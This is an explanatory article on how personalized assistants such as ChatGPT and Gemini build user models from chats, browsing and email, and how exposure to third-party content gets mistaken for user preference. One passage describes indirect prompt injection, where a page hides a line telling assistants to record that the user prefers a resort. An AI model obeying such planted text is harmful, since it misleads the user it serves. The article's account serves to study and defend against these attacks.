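# How Personalized Assistants Should Infer User Preferences Without Being Steered by Third Parties

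## How deployed assistants build a model of their user

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent that adapts its answers to the person using it. It relies on a *user model*, which is everything the assistant stores or infers about its user and uses to shape later answers. This includes stored notes, such as "vegetarian, lives near San Francisco", and guesses made on the spot, such as that this person will not want the steakhouse. The first personalized assistants learned mostly from what people typed into a chat window. By late 2026 the large assistants could also draw on email, photos, files and browsing. Other people wrote much of that material, so a user model built from it can end up describing what those people want.

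In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman spends an evening reading about a resort on the Californian coast because her sister is thinking of getting married there and wants to know what it costs. She reads the resort's own site, two travel blogs and a page from the local chamber of commerce, decides the place is overpriced, and closes the tabs. Three weeks later she asks her assistant for ideas for a long weekend, and it lists the resort first, describing it as somewhere she has been wanting to go. The assistant had only a record of what she read, and at some point before answering, it mistook her reading for a wish to visit.

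OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a help page for a web browser the company has since retired, listed examples of what the browser might remember, including one very close to this. It described a user as "interested in and planning and researching Big Sur travel" and named the sites behind the entry, among them the Big Sur Chamber of Commerce and various resort websites. "Researching" fairly describes someone who visits those pages, while "interested" and "planning" are inferences. Those inferences are probably right about most people who read that much about Big Sur, which is a good reason to build the product this way, but the woman with the engaged sister could have made the same visits.

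*Exposure* means that the user saw some content, such as the resort's price list, whether or not she chose it or agreed with it. *Endorsement* is her own act of adopting a preference by stating it, confirming it or making a deliberate choice based on it, as when she books a room or tells the assistant she would love to stay there. A *third party* is anyone other than the user whose content or payment could shape the user model, such as the resort's marketing staff or an advertiser who paid for the link she followed. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from and through which channel it arrived, for example "the resort's own website, opened in the browser on 3 May". Exposure is easy to log and much more common than endorsement, and most problems start when a system treats exposure as endorsement.

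### From a web page to an answer

Products differ in their details, but information passes through roughly six steps on its way to an answer: collection, extraction, consolidation, storage, retrieval and use.

Collection determines what data the system can use. In the resort case, the system collects the text of the pages and perhaps the times of the visits. It doesn't collect the phone call with the sister, which would have explained the visits, or the woman's thoughts as she read. Third parties wrote nearly all of the collected text, while the woman contributed only her clicks.

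During extraction, a language model reads the collected text and records what seems relevant to the user. This can turn a web page's praise for a resort's cliffside suites, for example, into a statement that the user is interested in cliffside suites. The rewording can remove the page's promotional tone and any sign of whether the user glanced at the page or spent an hour reading it.

Consolidation is the step in which the assistant condenses conversations or documents into short memory entries, often merging new material with old. Four page visits in May and a remark from last year about liking the sea might become one line about coastal resorts. Short entries tend to omit dates, doubts and contrary evidence because these take up room. By this stage the input is mostly text the model wrote, so nobody can tell from the style which parts originally came from the user and which from the resort.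 The model that consolidates memories can also be different from the one that talks to the user. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for a 2026 preview feature that built memories from screen captures, assigns consolidation to a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, in its sample settings.

An assistant stores its entries about the user but may delete the text they came from. Atlas, for instance, deleted the contents of a web page right after summarizing it and deleted the summary within seven days. This protects privacy, but it also means that a week later nobody could check a doubtful entry against the stored text.

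A user model's *memory* is the part that persists from one conversation to the next. An *inference* is a conclusion the system draws from evidence, either before storage or long after it. Suppose the memory holds only "read several pages about the resort", and the assistant concludes "wants to stay there" when the woman asks about weekends. She gets the same bad suggestion as if the system had stored the wish itself. But the mistake is easier to fix, because the memory is still true and the system only has to discard the conclusion.

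Retrieval selects the entries or documents that the model will read for the question at hand. The model answers without the rest, which may include the chat in which the woman called the resort absurdly expensive. The user may have written the retrieved text, or it may come from the model that wrote the memory entries. Where a system fetches original emails and pages, the model may also read third parties' own words.

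In the last step, the model writes its answer and tends to drop the uncertainty, so an entry based on one evening's reading becomes "since you love the coast". The user may also not see the entry's effect. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page describing the product as of autumn 2026, ChatGPT can use remembered details to word its web searches, so that a dietary preference narrows a search for restaurants. In the woman's case, an entry about coastal resorts could prompt a search that brings in more pages by resorts, and the resulting chat could then add to the memory that prompted the search.

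All of this can happen without an attack on the system. One kind of attack is *indirect prompt injection*, which is text in outside content that an AI model treats as an instruction from its user. For example, the resort could hide a line on its page telling every visiting assistant to remember that the reader prefers this resort. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for help and an attacker who has placed a prompt in a website the assistant then reads. A filter that catches hidden commands solves only part of the problem, because an honest brochure contains no instruction and can still leave a false entry behind.

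### ChatGPT: from saved facts to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) describes two ways to add a memory: the user could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could pick it up unprompted. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later puts a jellyfish in a party hat on a birthday card. Users could view and delete these entries, which OpenAI calls saved memories. Memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so deleting a chat did not delete the memories that came from it. This was a weak start for provenance, because without a link to the conversation, a user cannot check whether she typed the sentence herself or pasted it in from someone's email.

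OpenAI's own complaint was that the list missed most of what users didn't flag, and that what it did keep went stale. According to *Dreaming*, the June 2026 post that introduced the present system, ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company therefore added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and compiles memory without anyone asking. At first this supplemented the list. OpenAI considers the June 2026 version the first good enough to work alone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the resulting memory as a continuous prose profile that replaces the earlier bullet points and is divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

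The change of form can make a preference harder to trace. A separate list item can carry its own date and origin, but a sentence in a flowing profile may combine several conversations, so correcting it means working out which one introduced the error.

The newer system also infers more from what people say. OpenAI wants it to follow instructions about how to respond and respect stated constraints such as vegetarianism, but also to act on implicit preferences. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions. In the company's demonstration, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore, and ChatGPT builds the plan around wildlife photography, strict demands on air conditioning and a dislike of cramped solo seating, none of which the request mentions. For someone who really has those tastes, this plan is far better than a generic itinerary. Even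 one remark can be enough, as in OpenAI's example of a person who once said they like Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when they ask what to have for lunch.

Dreaming also revises entries as time passes. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This keeps entries from going stale, but if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the new entry could describe a trip she never took.

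Meanwhile, the range of inputs has widened. OpenAI's list, which varies by plan and region, covers past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. These inputs differ in who wrote them. Custom instructions are the user's direct guidance to the assistant. A chat mixes the user's messages with the model's replies and any text the user pasted in. A file may be a colleague's report, and an inbox consists mostly of what other people chose to send. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* through October 2026 add a plugin that takes notes on what everyone in a meeting says, connections to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, and "dots", always-on agents that keep working between conversations. Not all of this necessarily ends up in memory, but more and more of what ChatGPT handles for a user was not written by that user.

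ChatGPT shows users the highlights of their profile on a summary page. A "Sources" list under an answer may also point to the chat, file or email that helped personalize it, which provides some of the provenance that the 2024 design lacked. According to OpenAI, the summary can omit details from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually, and the list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

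### Browser memories, and what replaced them

Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, extended user modeling from conversations to the web pages a user read. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported the closure nine months after the October 2025 launch, and Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. Its browser memories remain the clearest public example of a user model built from pages that the user merely visited.

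When a user switched on this optional feature, OpenAI's servers summarized the pages she opened, and the system used the summaries to update a set of memories that she could inspect. Filters were meant to keep out identity numbers, bank details, addresses and medical records, and the system did not summarize pages on some sensitive sites, such as adult ones. These filters targeted private information, so they would not block a resort's sales copy, which contains none.

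The sample entries that OpenAI published vary in how far they go beyond the evidence. One records that the user regularly browses two named tea sites "for specialty tea shopping", which mostly describes behaviour but adds a purpose. The Big Sur entry goes further and attributes an interest and a plan to the user. It does name its sites, so a careful assistant or user could notice that a chamber of commerce and several resorts have a commercial stake in the trip. Browser memories also took the user's custom instructions and saved memories into account, so what the system already stored about a person could affect how it summarized her later reading. If an early entry was wrong, later ones might have been biased in the same direction.

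OpenAI kept browser memories separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, and former Atlas users' browsing history does not transfer automatically (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). The nearest current counterpart is Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac that launched four days after Atlas shut down and covers any apps and websites the user selects. It replaced Chronicle, a preview feature that captured the screen. Computer History instead uses clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between apps, and context from the Mac's accessibility system (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*). The Mac holds these events for up to 48 hours, OpenAI's servers turn them into memories, and the finished memories stay on the user's computer as plain text files (9to5Mac, *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*).

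What a user types is better evidence about her than the text on pages she views, because she wrote it. But she may be replying to a client or searching on a friend's behalf, and the surrounding context can still include other people's words. OpenAI warns that Computer History can raise the risk of prompt injection from malicious content in apps and websites.

### Google's Personal Intelligence

ChatGPT's dreaming does much of its work before the user asks anything, while Google's design does more of it when the user asks a question. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the feature on 14 January 2026 as an optional beta for paying subscribers in the United States. The feature lets Gemini, Google's assistant, draw on the user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward gives the example of a visit to a tyre shop, where he asked for his minivan's tyre size.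 Gemini also proposed an all-weather option, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in his photos.

Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that the Gemini 3 model can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google handles this with "context packing", in which the model searches the user's data for material relevant to the question, and the system selects and condenses the findings until they fit. If someone asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model looks through recent emails for the booking and the flight, then for past restaurant reservations that suggest what the user likes. It can also use saved places, photos, earlier Gemini chats, search queries and YouTube history.

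These items differ greatly as evidence of what someone wants. Saving a restaurant is deliberate and comes close to endorsing it. A past reservation shows that the user went, or at least meant to, but a client may have picked the place. A YouTube history mixes videos the user looked for with videos YouTube recommended. Venkatachary describes how the system gathers such signals but gives no rule for weighing a saved place against a watched video.

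Fetching the originals at answer time lets the model read the confirmation email itself instead of a note that software made about it months earlier. Gemini also tries to point to the material it used so that the user can verify it, and a bad inference need not be stored as a fact. But the system has to draw the inference afresh for each question, from an inbox to which anyone with the address can send mail. Because earlier Gemini chats are among the sources, a wrong guess in one answer could also be used as evidence in the next. Google acknowledges several kinds of misreading, including mistaking a relative's interests for the user's own.

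Companies other than OpenAI and Google also offer this sort of personalization. Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI all gained memory features during 2025.

### Two ways to get the user wrong

Each of these designs can make two kinds of error. It can accept a preference the user does not hold, as with the resort, or it can miss one she does hold, and suggest a steakhouse to a vegetarian who mentioned her diet a year ago. An assistant could avoid the first error by storing and inferring nothing, or nearly eliminate the second by treating every page and message as a statement of what the user wants, but neither assistant would be much use.

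OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory largely to reduce missed preferences. Saved memories left too much out, so OpenAI let the system record information without being asked and then gave it more text to draw on. The company's own tests show large gains in recalling facts and following preferences. But accepting weaker evidence also makes the system more likely to mistake something the user only read for something she wants, and users notice these false preferences less often than missed ones. A vegetarian who is recommended a steakhouse notices and complains, while a user whose assistant wrongly puts a resort at the top of her list sees a plausible suggestion and may never learn which alternatives it displaced. Third parties also have a reason to encourage false preferences, since the resort gains if the assistant infers that she wants to go there.

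An assistant that ignores weak evidence can lose useful information about its user. Woodward gives the example of a man whose library holds hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays. A system that discarded the photos as unreliable would avoid that mistake, but it would also lose its best evidence of how the man likes to spend his time.

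## What statements, choices and views reveal about preferences

Wanting to stay at the Californian resort would explain why the woman spent an evening reading about it, but doing her sister a favour would explain it equally well. An assistant should base its conclusion on how likely she was to do that reading if she wanted to go, compared with how likely she was to do it if she didn't.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two figures with the *prior*, which is the probability of the preference before the evidence came in:

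P(interest | act) = P(act | interest) × P(interest) ÷ [P(act | interest) × P(interest) + P(act | no interest) × P(no interest)]

The *likelihood ratio* is P(act | interest) divided by P(act | no interest), where the vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the prior odds of interest by this ratio gives the new odds. If interested and uninterested people perform an act equally often, the ratio is 1 and the act should not change the user model.

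Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has opened a resort's page and that 5% of users like her would be interested in a trip there. If she had to look for the page herself, an interested user might open it with probability 0.6 and an uninterested one with probability 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is interested is then 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.0095), so the assistant should be 76% sure. Now suppose instead that a travel blog she was reading showed a large picture of the resort with a link to the page. If interested readers still open it with probability 0.6 but uninterested ones now do so with probability 0.2, the probability that she is interested is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.19), or 14%. Even if the picture also raised the figure for interested readers to 0.9, the answer would be only 19%.

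Both versions of the story leave the same entry in the browser history. To tell them apart, the assistant needs to know that she arrived through a prominent link and to estimate how many people follow such links without caring much where they go.

### The options behind a choice

The likelihoods have to come from somewhere, and researchers usually get them from a *choice model*, a formula for how people pick among options. The most common is the Boltzmann model, also called softmax or logit:

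P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here C is the set of options, c is the one the person picks, r(c) is how much she values it, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks what she values. If the resort is worth 2 to her and an inland hotel 1 (invented values again), she picks the resort 73% of the time at β = 1, 99% of the time at β = 5, and half the time at β = 0, where her choices are random. If the options also include a second beach resort that she values just as much, she picks the first one only 42% of the time at β = 1, although her tastes haven't changed. So a choice is hard to interpret without knowing which options she turned down.

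Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this idea to nearly everything a person does around a robot. They treat each act as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. Someone who hits a robot's off switch has chosen to stop it rather than let it carry on, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was bad. Someone who demonstrates a task has chosen one path out of all those they could have taken. An instruction such as "Do not go into the water" is a choice among sentences. A robot could obey it by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

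To use the formula, the system also needs what Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function, which translates each option into an outcome that it can score. Pressing the off switch, for example, translates into the robot staying where it is. They warn that an implicit set of options is risky, because a system that guesses the set wrongly may infer the wrong preference. For a personal assistant, most of the sets are implicit:

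| What the woman does | What she chose among | What the assistant usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I'd love to stay there" | Anything else she could have written, or nothing | The sentence and the chat around it |
| Deletes the resort from a draft itinerary | Leaving it in, or replacing it | Both versions of the draft |
| Books a room | Other hotels, other dates, staying at home | The confirmation, rarely the alternatives |
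| Clicks a link | The other links on the page, or none | The page she opened, seldom the page she came from |
| Leaves a page open | Reading it, ignoring it, closing it | The fact that it was open |

She had clicked the largest picture on a blog, but the assistant that arrived at 76% treated her click as if she had picked the resort from the whole web.

Language models can supply the likelihoods. In *Where and What* (2026), a paper on conversational recommendation, a model estimates how likely a user would be to say something like "Any other options?" if she liked an item and if she disliked it, then compares the two. Giving a model a list of past choices and asking it to infer the user's preferences works less well. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) compared that approach with explicit Bayesian updating, and on four datasets the model that only read the choices fell further behind as they accumulated,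 by up to 17 percentage points.

Preferences are slow to learn even from clean data. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulated 200 users who each saw two answers per round and could pick one or reject both. After ten rounds, the system had closed 29% of the gap between serving the average user's tastes and knowing the individual's. The system had advantages for learning that a browser history doesn't offer. It knew both options, drew one of them at random, and faced simulated users who followed the logit formula exactly.

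Jeon and colleagues combine several acts by multiplying their likelihoods, which, they note, requires the acts to be independent of one another once the person's preferences are fixed. An advertiser can break that condition without deceiving anyone. Suppose the resort buys the top spot on five blogs and the woman opens the link each time. Taken alone, each view has the same likelihood ratio as in the blog example, 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. An assistant that treats the views as independent multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability from 5% to 93%. But some people open whatever is at the top of a page, and someone who did so once out of habit will probably do it again. If habit fully explains the other four views, their ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%, where the first view put it. The right figure is probably in between, and the assistant can't estimate it without knowing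 that one buyer placed all five links.

### What people get to see

The invented likelihoods are based on the assumption that prominence draws clicks from people who aren't interested. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 585 Reddit users, who saw screenshots of ten posts from the site's popular feed and chose one to three to read further. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions, so the posts themselves could not explain differences between positions. A post's odds of selection were roughly 40% lower in the lower half of the feed than in the top spot. Participants' ratings of the posts' relevance did not change detectably with position, and only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices. Static screenshots simplify a real feed, but the experiment separates attention from interest well,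 and it suggests that asking people why they clicked would not have uncovered the effect.

Search engineers have long used a simple formula to account for an item's position on the page. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), the probability of a click is the probability that the item is relevant to the user multiplied by the probability that the user examines that position. A system that knows the second probability can correct for it. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which divides each click by the probability of examination, so a click on a position that one user in ten examines counts ten times. This corrects averages over many clicks, but it doesn't mean that a particular user who scrolled to the bottom of a page wants what they clicked there ten times as much.

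*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) cites work showing that flexible click models may be unable to separate interest from attention unless documents swap positions or share enough features across ranks. It also argues against treating rank purely as a source of bias. Users know that a search engine tries to put the best results first, so clicking the top result can be a sensible use of that information. This is a fair point about search results, and it means an assistant should not discount all prominent links equally. A top position that an advertiser paid for deserves less trust.

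Selection also distorts measurements of a system's accuracy. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, illustrate this with an imaginary film site where horror fans give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, while romance fans do the opposite. People mostly rate films they like, so the site collects very few one-star ratings, and a model that wrongly predicts five stars from every user for every film will look accurate.

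They then measured the effect on a film dataset in which they had filled in every rating and revealed about 5% of them in a realistic pattern. One set of predictions replaced many true one-star ratings with fives, and another replaced the same number of four-star ratings with fives. The first set's average error was 0.102 stars, about four times the second's 0.026. On the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. Dividing each visible error by the probability that the rating would be visible recovered the true figures almost exactly.

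This correction requires every rating to have some chance of appearing, and the system must know or estimate that chance. A platform that decides what to show can record it, but an assistant reading someone's browser history mostly can't, because search engines, advertisers and friends determined what that person saw. The assistant's own suggestions add to the problem. If it only proposes trips to the coast, it will collect plenty of evidence about coastal hotels and none about whether the user would have preferred the mountains.

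### Choosing what one would rather not have

Even if the assistant knew exactly what the woman saw and what she passed over, her choices could still differ from what she wants on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might take this as a sign of enjoyment and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will put it out of reach.

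Their model splits a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a reflective one. With probability *p*, which they call moreishness, an item hooks the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. Each item it wants is worth *v* on average, and the time could have gone to something else worth *W*. For a user who visits at all, this gives:

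Expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0, for example, the user stays for five items on average and gains 5. If the platform finds content that holds her considered interest longer, raising *q* to 0.875, she stays for eight items and gains 8. If it makes the content more moreish, raising *p* to 0.75, she also stays for eight items but gains only 2. A platform that measures session length would record the same improvement in both cases. As *p* rises further, her sessions lengthen and her gain shrinks, reaching zero at ten items. Beyond that she stops visiting altogether, although her longer sessions had looked like growing satisfaction.

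In this model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, so the mistake comes from equating behaviour with preference and would occur even without a profit motive. The model includes content that people overconsume, but also content for which longer use does mean greater benefit. Its main philosophical assumption is that people's actual preferences are what they want on reflection, though one could reasonably object that enjoyment in the moment counts too. The model also holds tastes fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where exposure changes them.

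Field evidence supports the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran a pre-registered audit of Twitter for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants attributed much of this to feeds that rank for engagement. Because the researchers deliberately excluded people who showed no gap, the interviews help explain the gap but can't show how common it is.

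### From statements down to views

The main kinds of evidence about preferences are, roughly from strongest to weakest: explicit statements, corrections and edits, choices that take money or effort, clicks, and views. Evidence is weaker when people often produce it without holding the preference it suggests. There are exceptions, such as a click on a page that took effort to find, which can be stronger evidence than a polite remark.

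A statement ranks first because people rarely write "I'd love to stay there" about a place they don't care for. When a statement misleads, it is usually because the assistant applies it outside the setting where it holds. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that the same person wants different answers when exploring a subject at leisure and when making an urgent decision. People may also describe the person they would like to be, a concern that led Kim and colleagues to have participants build a news feed for an invented character instead of for themselves. Stated interests also cover only part of what people do. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of logs from a news app and found that users' most-clicked category was among their stated interests 77% of the time, but matching users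 with other people's stated interests still gave 62%.

An edit is almost as good, because the assistant has both its own draft and the version the user preferred. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that asks a language model to explain each substantial edit as a short description of a preference, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores the description with the context, and for a new task it retrieves descriptions from the most similar past contexts. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Context mattered greatly for summaries, where methods that learned a single preference for every kind of document led to 20 to 35% *more* editing than no learning.

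The main test used GPT-4 as the user, with hidden preferences that the researchers had written, so every edit had a preference behind it. Real edits can have other causes. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical encounters in which software drafted the clinical note and a clinician revised it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the software's input supported. The clinician may have known about a recent lab result or a conversation in the corridor. Their classification separates such additions from corrections of the software's errors and from changes of personal style. Only the style changes reflect preferences in the ordinary sense. Similarly, someone who changes "Friday" to "Saturday" in a draft invitation is probably correcting the date, and an assistant should not infer that she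 prefers Saturdays.

A choice that takes money or time off, such as booking a resort room, is strong evidence of a preference because people rarely spend either on things that don't interest them. But the booking doesn't show what constrained the choice. A user may have booked the resort because a wedding was being held there or because everything else was full, and the confirmation email would look the same in each case.

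Clicking takes almost no effort, and position and curiosity explain much of what people click. In Park's logs, 65% of clicks came through headline areas of the app, and a click recorded only that someone had opened an article, not whether they read it. Even repeated clicks don't establish which preference led to them. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a test of assistants that learn from browsing, includes a user who keeps clicking both "Mystery" and "Ratings>6.0" on a film site. Choosing the most frequent category worked reasonably well only when the system already knew which kind of preference the question concerned.

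Views are the weakest evidence of a user's preferences, since a page can sit open in a tab while the user does something else. They are also the easiest evidence for third parties to produce, by buying ad space or sending email.

### Setting a price on weak evidence

Most of the available evidence about users' preferences is weak. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for personalized assistants from over a million social media events. It covers 200 synthetic users, whose histories they resampled from pooled real ones. About 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes, comments and follows, while nearly 64% came from users scrolling past a post.

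A single scroll-past is weak evidence of dislike, because people skip most things, including things they like. Suppose someone skips 60% of the posts on subjects she enjoys and 70% of the rest. One skip then lowers the odds that she enjoys the subject by only a seventh, while ten independent skips would cut the odds to about a fifth of their original value. *PersonaMem-v3* similarly never draws a conclusion from a single scroll-past, but many similar ones within a short time can become a candidate for an active dislike. For any other type of event, the system generates up to three candidate preferences, deliberately including far-fetched ones, and then looks for support elsewhere in the user's history.

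Each explicit event that supports a claimed preference, such as a like or comment, adds 1 point, and each implicit one, such as a lingering view, adds 0.5. Contradictory events weaken the claim. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit (20 likes or comments) and 50 if it is implicit (100 lingering views). Short-term wishes need only 3 points because they have less time to gather support. Jiang and colleagues chose these values by trial on their own dataset, so they don't establish how many views equal a like in general. Requiring more events when the evidence is weaker is sound, but the points depend on the type of event and not on who put the post in front of the user, so a heavy advertising campaign could supply many of the 100 views.

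Online shops face the same problem, and *BehaviorMem* (2026) builds user memory from their behaviour logs. *CLEAR* (2026) is a recommender that describes each user's interests in plain phrases. A phrase that the system inferred must match enough of what the user did, and she separately reviews whether she endorses it. Interests that she declares herself don't need behavioural support, since a new interest may have no history yet. Under such a scheme, the woman's evening of reading could count as behavioural support for "coastal resorts", but she would strike the phrase out on seeing it because the interest was her sister's.

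## Whose preference was recorded

Better evidence would not have prevented the assistant's mistake about the resort. If the woman had gone on to pay the deposit for her sister's wedding there, the assistant would have had evidence of a choice that cost real money, but the preference would still have been her sister's.

*Attribution* means judging whose preference a text or an act expresses. Provenance helps but doesn't settle this. The assistant may know that the deposit receipt came from the resort's booking system and reached the woman's inbox on 3 June, and still wrongly record that she loves beach weddings. It can also attribute a preference correctly with almost no provenance. An undated note that reads "my sister wants a beach wedding" leaves little doubt that the preference is the sister's.

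### Errors without an attacker

Venkatachary lists several errors of this sort among the known problems of Google's Personal Intelligence. In one, Gemini finds a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought as a birthday present for a brother, concludes that the user likes heavy metal and suggests nearby concerts. Shared accounts cause the same confusion and offer fewer clues for resolving it. When a household watches YouTube through one account, the history shows which account played a video but not who was watching, so even perfect records of where the data came from can't identify the person.

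Another user on the list buys the first book in a series, returns it the next day and later gets a recommendation for the second. The system identified the right person, since the user did buy the book for themselves, but it wrongly treated a confirmation email as proof of a completed purchase. Venkatachary says the model often does this.

To interpret the brother's tickets correctly, an assistant also needs to know something about the family. Gemini sometimes labels a sibling as a friend or mistakes a mother for a grandmother, and an assistant that doesn't know the user has a brother can't record the taste in music as his. Venkatachary gives no rates for these errors. Users can correct Gemini in the chat, but it sometimes misses the corrections.

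The Bayesian reasoning of the previous section extends to gifts if the assistant treats the purpose of the purchase as one more unknown. Once it has seen the receipt:

P(likes metal) = P(likes metal | for self) × P(for self) + P(likes metal | gift) × P(gift)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of metal ticket purchases are for the buyer and the rest are gifts. If 95% of people who buy for themselves like the music, and 10% of people who buy gifts do, the assistant should be 78% sure that a user with a ticket receipt likes metal. If the calendar shows a brother's birthday on the night of the concert, and this raises the chance of a gift to 90%, the figure drops to about 19%, even though the receipt and its provenance are the same.

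Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, ran a controlled test of the gift problem using pairs of user histories on ten topics. In one history of each pair the user buys something for themselves, and in the other the purchase is a gift. The question and its four possible answers are the same for both histories, so the researchers can trace a change in the answer to the purpose of the purchase. One model reads the history and writes a memory, and a second model answers from that memory without seeing the history. When an answer is wrong, the researchers can therefore tell whether the first model left the word "gift" out of the memory or the second model ignored it.

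One memory system stores each belief about the user with its evidence, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status (current, replaced or withdrawn). In one example, a user on a late shift orders dinner to a hospital. The system shares the hospital's address and the fact that the user eats a bland diet. It leaves out a stored vegetarian preference, which applies to the user's partner.

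A scope field handles the partner well, but the format has no field for the person who holds the preference, so the wording of the belief or its scope has to identify them. The training examples may not teach the system to identify that person carefully, because the record that Lu and colleagues inserted for each current preference gave its evidence as a statement by the user and its scope as "always". The system answered personal questions more accurately than the best competing memory, by 4.8 and 4.6 percentage points with two models. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields lowered accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.9 points, so most of that gain came from elsewhere. The scores also cover personalization in general, and attributing preferences to the right person is a small part of that.

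### How "the article recommends" becomes "the user prefers"

When a user and her assistant discuss a travel article, the conversation may contain the sentence "The article recommends the resort for families". A summarizer may drop the attribution to the article and keep "The resort is good for families". Because the memory is supposed to describe the user, the next rewrite may change this to "The user is interested in family resorts", and a later merge may change that to "The user prefers family resorts".

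In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often consolidation does this. Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, contains 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair include the same claim, but in one the user states it, while in the other it comes from somewhere else and the user never adopts it.

In one pair, a user asks about the cancellation policy for a reservation. In the first version, the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the tool that looks up the policy also returns a line citing a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. Given the second version and a neutral instruction to extract lasting information, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

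Zhan and colleagues count this as an upgrade because the memory omits the source and gives the claim more authority than the source justifies. They tested seven sets of consolidation instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory software, with each of seven language models. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination stored none of the claims that users hadn't adopted, so it had nothing to upgrade.

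On average, the systems dropped 74.0% of these claims, upgraded 17.8% and kept 8.2% with the source intact. Most of the protection therefore came from forgetting, and more than two thirds of the claims that the systems kept lost their source. Forgetting also has a drawback, because the same systems dropped 38.5% of the claims that users had stated themselves.

When the researchers marked the claim in each conversation and told the model to store it, the upgrade rate rose to 55.8%. They then added an instruction to preserve who had made each claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. This source-aware extraction cut the upgrade rate to 9.9%, while the systems kept almost as many of the claims. Results varied by model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro still upgrading 0.6% of the claims and GPT-5.4 mini 29.7%.

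The ordinary instructions differed in the same way. One set, written by the researchers, asked for concise statements and told the model not to add information about sources. With these instructions, 92 to 100% of the unadopted claims that a model kept became upgrades, depending on the model. Another set, adapted from the widely used memory library LangMem, asked the model to add caveats to uncertain or reported information, and the range was 26 to 63%. Some of the stripping therefore results from what developers ask for.

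These totals mix several kinds of claim, and preferences did better than most:

| What the source provided | What the memory must not turn it into | Upgraded, all cases | Upgraded, among claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party's report about the user | A fact about the user | 39.1% | 71.5% |
| An outside procedure | A standing rule | 34.2% | 85.5% |
| A suggestion by the assistant | A decision by the user | 13.0% | 47.4% |
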